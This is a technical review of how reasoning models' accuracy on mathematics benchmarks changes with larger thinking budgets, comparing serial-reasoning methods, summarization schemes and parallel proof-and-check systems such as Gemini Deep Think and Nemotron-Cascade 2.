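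The time a person needs for a problem is also different from the time a model needs, and the two are easy to confuse. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* moves from o1's steady gains on the AIME to FrontierMath, a set of problems that each take expert mathematicians hours. Students taking the AIME have an average of 12 minutes per problem, while a model can write 20,000 tokens in 200 seconds. A problem that takes a person five hours may take a model ten minutes, or the model may be unable to solve it, so we can't use the human time to pick a point on the model's curve of accuracy against thinking budget.

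### Which result is to be predicted

It is easiest to forecast a model's score on the same test. If a model already scores 78% on the AIME and longer thinking doesn't make it worse, its score with hours of thought must lie between 78% and 100%. A logistic curve may well predict that score within ten points, but the narrow range limits how much we can learn about long thinking from an accurate prediction.

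Short runs on a harder test are a better basis for predicting longer runs on it than any number of AIME runs, but they may still provide little data to fit. If a model solves none of 30 problems with one attempt at each, its true success rate could be zero or nearly 10%, and these rates lead to very different predictions for longer runs. It would help to know whether the failed attempts contained workable strategies, which a score of zero doesn't show.

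A single unsolved problem differs from a test because the model either solves it or doesn't. Even a perfect forecast that a model will solve 60% of a hard test doesn't show which problems it will solve, and an open problem may be far harder than any on the test. Brown's example is the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved at what he called a very low cost. Afterward, people found that GPT-5.5 could reach the disproof with some steering. Brown estimates that an automatic search with GPT-5.5 might have cost up to $100,000, but he made the estimate when a successful route was already known. Before that, nobody could have said whether spending $100,000 would produce a disproof.

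Lightman said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that a model might need a thousand years to solve some of the central unsolved problems of mathematics.

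## What curves at much larger budgets show

Several groups have tested models on mathematics with budgets far above the usual cap of 32,768 tokens, so we can now compare parts of the extrapolation with measurements. Academic groups have mostly trained small models to keep reasoning past the lengths used in training. Google DeepMind and Nvidia have run larger systems and used most of the extra compute for parallel attempts.

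### Reasoning past the training limit

Developers limit how long a reasoning model's chains can be during training. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters performed beyond that limit. The models answered each AIME 2025 problem 16 times with up to about 32K tokens, roughly one and a half to two times their training limits. The researchers then truncated the responses to estimate accuracy at smaller budgets. Accuracy mostly leveled off at 16K tokens, and doubling the budget to 32K added almost nothing.

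Setlur and colleagues explain this by treating a chain of thought as a series of guesses that ends when the model recognizes one as correct. The chance of success grows with the number of guesses, as it does for repeated attempts with a perfect checker, except that here the model does the checking. If it can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, extra guesses don't help.

Results on two simple tasks fit this explanation. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a proposal is much easier than finding one. A small Llama model trained with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those lengths. On five-digit multiplication, where checking an answer takes about as much work as computing it, accuracy rose by at most 2% over a 16-fold increase in length. Longer chains helped there too when the researchers first taught the model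 to check its intermediate steps. AIME problems probably vary in how easy they are to check. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but checking how many pairs satisfy a condition may mean counting them again.

The training method follows from this explanation. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of everything in a failed attempt, including the marker that ended it, so the model becomes more likely to continue and check again. The length limit in training also matters. A model trained with a limit of 4K tokens learned to finish early, and its accuracy did not improve between 8K and 32K. Training at 16K gave a lower score at 16K than training at 8K and then allowing 16K.

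Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with an 8K-token limit, then on harder ones with a 16K limit. Its score rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025. The final model kept improving up to 32K tokens, twice its training limit, whereas after the first stage the gains shrank beyond 24K. The researchers say the main obstacle to going further is the base model's tendency to repeat itself in long outputs.

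### Continuing from a short record

In the Delethink experiments of *The Markovian Thinker*, a 1.5B model reasoned in chunks of up to 8K tokens, carrying over only the problem and the last 4K tokens from one chunk to the next. Training allowed five chunks, or 24K tokens in total (8K + 4 × 4K). A second copy of the model, trained in the ordinary way with the same 24K limit, stopped improving at that length. The Delethink model kept improving up to 128K tokens, 2.4 doublings beyond the training limit, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The paper gives most of these curves only as charts.

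Deleting old text also reduces the compute needed to train on long chains. In an ordinary chain, the model processes every earlier token at each step, so total compute grows with the square of the length. With fixed-size chunks, it grows in proportion to the length. For chains averaging 94K tokens, the paper estimates that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27. After another 150 training steps with a 96K limit, the model scored 49% on AIME 2024, using 36K tokens on average. This at least matched the accuracy of the 24K version when it extrapolated to a 128K limit.

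At least part of the ordinary model's plateau came from stopping its reasoning early. When the researchers ran that model in 8K chunks without further training, its AIME 2025 accuracy rose nearly 4 points above the plateau, so it could already solve more of the problems than it had at the plateau. They suggest that a model whose context never holds more than 8K tokens of its own work behaves as if it still has room to continue.

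Making a model continue with "Wait" had the opposite effect. On AIME 2024, repeated restarts lengthened the original 1.5B model's reasoning from about 17K to 25K tokens, and its accuracy fell steadily, from 29.3% without forcing to 24.6% with it. A 7B model also lost about 4 points, while a 14B model gained 1. With 128 attempts per problem, sampling error is below half a point, so this is much firmer evidence of a decline on the AIME than the 0.9-point fall in *When More Thinking Hurts*. In one example, the 1.5B model kept the correct answer, 113, through its first restarts and then changed it to 15. Whether a model benefits from more thinking therefore depends partly on how the run continues past the point where it would have stopped.

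In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached much larger budgets by having a 4B model summarize its own work. The model reasons for a stretch, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and starts again from the problem and the summary. In one published example, the task is to find distinct squares that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The first summary lists 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as the only combination found so far, and the model begins the next stretch by checking it. No stretch is longer than the 16K tokens allowed in training, so a 512K budget takes at least 32 stretches.

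| Method and model size | Training limit | Longest test | Doublings past training | Time at 100 tokens per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3, 1.7B | 16K | 32K | 1 | 5.5 minutes | 43.8% on AIME 2025 |
| Delethink, 1.5B | 24K | 128K | 2.4 | 22 minutes | Still rising on AIME and HMMT |
| Reasoning Cache, 4B | 16K | 256K | 4 | 44 minutes | 41% to 58% on IMO-AnswerBench |
| Reasoning Cache, 4B | 16K | 512K | 5 | 87 minutes | 40% to nearly 70% on HMMT November 2025 |

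In the two Reasoning Cache results, accuracy rises by about 6 points per doubling of the budget on HMMT and about 4 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. Both gains are smaller than the 8 or 9 points for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the models and tests are different. The score counts only the answer from the last stretch, so it could have fallen if the model had often abandoned correct answers. The program sets the number of stretches, so the model used the tokens it was allowed.

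This is the best evidence here that a model can use long serial thinking. The 4.5-hour run of 1.62 million tokens is only 1.6 doublings beyond 512K tokens, compared with 6.3 beyond 20,000. But the result weakens the assumption that a long run is just more of the same thinking that an AIME curve measures. Wu and colleagues report that models trained with earlier methods, which kept one uninterrupted chain, typically stopped improving at three to four times the training length. The further gains came from a different procedure, in which the model sees only a short summary of its earlier work. That procedure may suit contest problems better than a long proof with many intermediate results. In *The Markovian Thinker*, two larger models without Delethink training did worse on large crosswords when they worked in chunks, where they could lose words they had already found.

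Small models may not be able to organize such a run without training. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) let the 4B model that Wu and colleagues started from pass subtasks to as many as six copies of itself, each with its own 8K-token context. Accuracy on 238 AIME and HMMT problems fell from 37.1% to 16.2%, even though the total allowance rose from 8K to 56K tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well with the extra contexts as without them. After Li and colleagues trained the small model to delegate, it benefited from the larger allowance and kept improving when given more compute than was used in training.

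Models that write proofs have used millions of tokens per problem, spread over many sequences. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write olympiad proofs, partly with the summarizing method from *Reasoning Cache*. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, it scored 40% in an ordinary run and 57% with up to 2 million tokens per problem. The larger run starts from a pool of independent proofs, as *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains. The model merges random groups of them over several rounds, then compares the results in pairs until one is left. This takes about 22 times as many tokens as the ordinary run, or 4.5 doublings, so the gain is just under 4 points per doubling. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain of 2 million tokens would take more than five and a half hours, but the larger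 run can be faster because the model can write all the proofs in a round at the same time.

### Gemini Deep Think

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether gains from more compute continue on much harder problems. They varied the compute of Gemini Deep Think, a system that explores several ideas in parallel, on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench. They ran each problem once at each compute level, without tools, and human experts graded the proofs.

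The researchers varied parallel thinking, so the horizontal axis does not measure how long the model spent on a single line of thought. A rising curve would show that exploring more ideas helps, but not what one line of thought could achieve with more time.

On the olympiad problems, scores rose substantially over several orders of magnitude of compute and then reached a plateau. The paper mentions the plateau when describing preparations for the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), so it probably refers to the version from that time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists that version's score as 65.7%. A January 2026 version reached about 90% on the same problems, according to the chart description in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), so the older version had not reached the test's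 ceiling. If the plateau was the older version's, a straight line through the rising part of its curve would have wrongly predicted further gains from more compute.

With one run on each of 30 problems, the standard error of a score can be as high as 9 points, so the location of the plateau is uncertain. The difference between the two versions is clearer. Feng and colleagues report that the January version needed about 100 times less compute than the July version for the same score. That factor is slightly larger than the 81-fold increase in compute assumed in the extrapolation from 20,000 tokens to a 4.5-hour run, so half a year of development had about the same effect as that increase. At extreme scale, the January version also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, which the July version had failed to solve. The problem had been public for six months by then, and the researchers do not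 claim that the model had never seen it.

Feng and colleagues also ran the January version on FutureMath Basic, an internal set of PhD-level exercises, which tests more directly whether gains carry over from contests to harder mathematics. According to the chart description, the score was 0% at the lowest compute, reached an early peak of 30%, then fluctuated before reaching a final high of about 38%. The score therefore rose with compute here too, but unevenly and to a much lower level. Larger budgets could still bring large gains, because a low score can be the early part of a long rise, as in the hypothetical harder test with item response theory. The results do show that a score of 90% on olympiad problems is a poor guide to the score on harder exercises.

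Mathematicians who assessed the model found that its mistakes and hallucinations made it ineffective for longer, more complex arguments. Feng and colleagues concluded that inference-time scaling alone would not be enough for research mathematics. They also describe a more encouraging case, a calculation in arithmetic geometry that no model could do at first. They saw clear progress as compute grew, and the July 2025 version eventually found the answer. The paper describes this one problem because it led to a successful project, so the case doesn't show how often more compute solves research problems.

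The researchers then built Aletheia, an agent with separate components for writing, checking and revising solutions. It repeats these steps until the checker approves a solution or it reaches a preset limit on attempts. On the olympiad problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools, higher than Deep Think scored at any scale tested with the same underlying model. On the PhD-level exercises, it scored about 46%. It returned solutions for fewer than 60% of those exercises, but more than 82% of the solutions were correct. The researchers couldn't set Aletheia's compute precisely, so it appears as a single point on each chart and we can't tell how its accuracy depends on the budget.

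Aletheia outperformed Deep Think even at larger compute scales, so how a system organizes its work can matter more than how much compute it uses. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought may make a wrong solution seem better supported than it is, which would explain why the model notices more flaws when it checks the solution separately. If they are right, one uninterrupted chain may be a poor use of several hours, even for a model that can keep going.

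### Rounds of proving and checking

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses a method closer to serial work, because each round builds on the one before. In the standard setting, the model writes 128 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It selects the 32 best, pairs each with eight critical reviews of that proof, and writes four revised versions of each, which makes 128 proofs for the next round. On the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, the score rose from 40.7 after round 1 to 53.4 after round 5. That is a gain of 12.7 points over 2.3 doublings in the number of rounds, or 5.5 points per doubling.

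In the first round alone, the model writes 128 proofs and makes 128 × 64 = 8,192 checks, so the 40.7 is not comparable with the score of a single attempt. Later rounds also provide more proofs to choose from, and some of the gain could come from that rather than from revision. Yang and colleagues don't separate the two effects. To save compute, they also gave 11 of the 30 problems fewer proofs and only two rounds, so any gain after round 2 must come from the other 19.

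The grading adds another uncertainty. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, graded every proof 64 times. A proof got zero if any grade was zero, and otherwise got the average. Yang and colleagues chose this rule after simple averaging gave a different model 73.8, compared with 61.9 from human graders. The stricter rule gave 57.7. The same grader had generated the examples from which Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned to write and check proofs. Repeated revision could therefore raise the proofs' grades more than it improves their correctness. Human grading of rounds 1 and 5 would show how much of the gain is real.

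With that reservation, the result supports the premise that a model can use additional thinking, at least over five rounds. It doesn't show whether accuracy would keep rising over twenty or fifty.

### No axis in hours

The horizontal axes of these curves show tokens, relative compute or rounds, not wall-clock hours. The METR chart in Ord's essay uses a time budget, but it covers machine-learning research tasks, not mathematics.

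The number of rounds gives only an upper limit on time. Nemotron-Cascade 2 can generate up to 256K tokens in one call, which takes 44 minutes at 100 tokens per second. Each round needs at least one call to write a proof and another to check it, so five rounds could take up to about seven hours if the slowest call at each step reached the token limit and all calls within a step ran in parallel. If the longest calls used only 32K tokens, five rounds would take 55 minutes.
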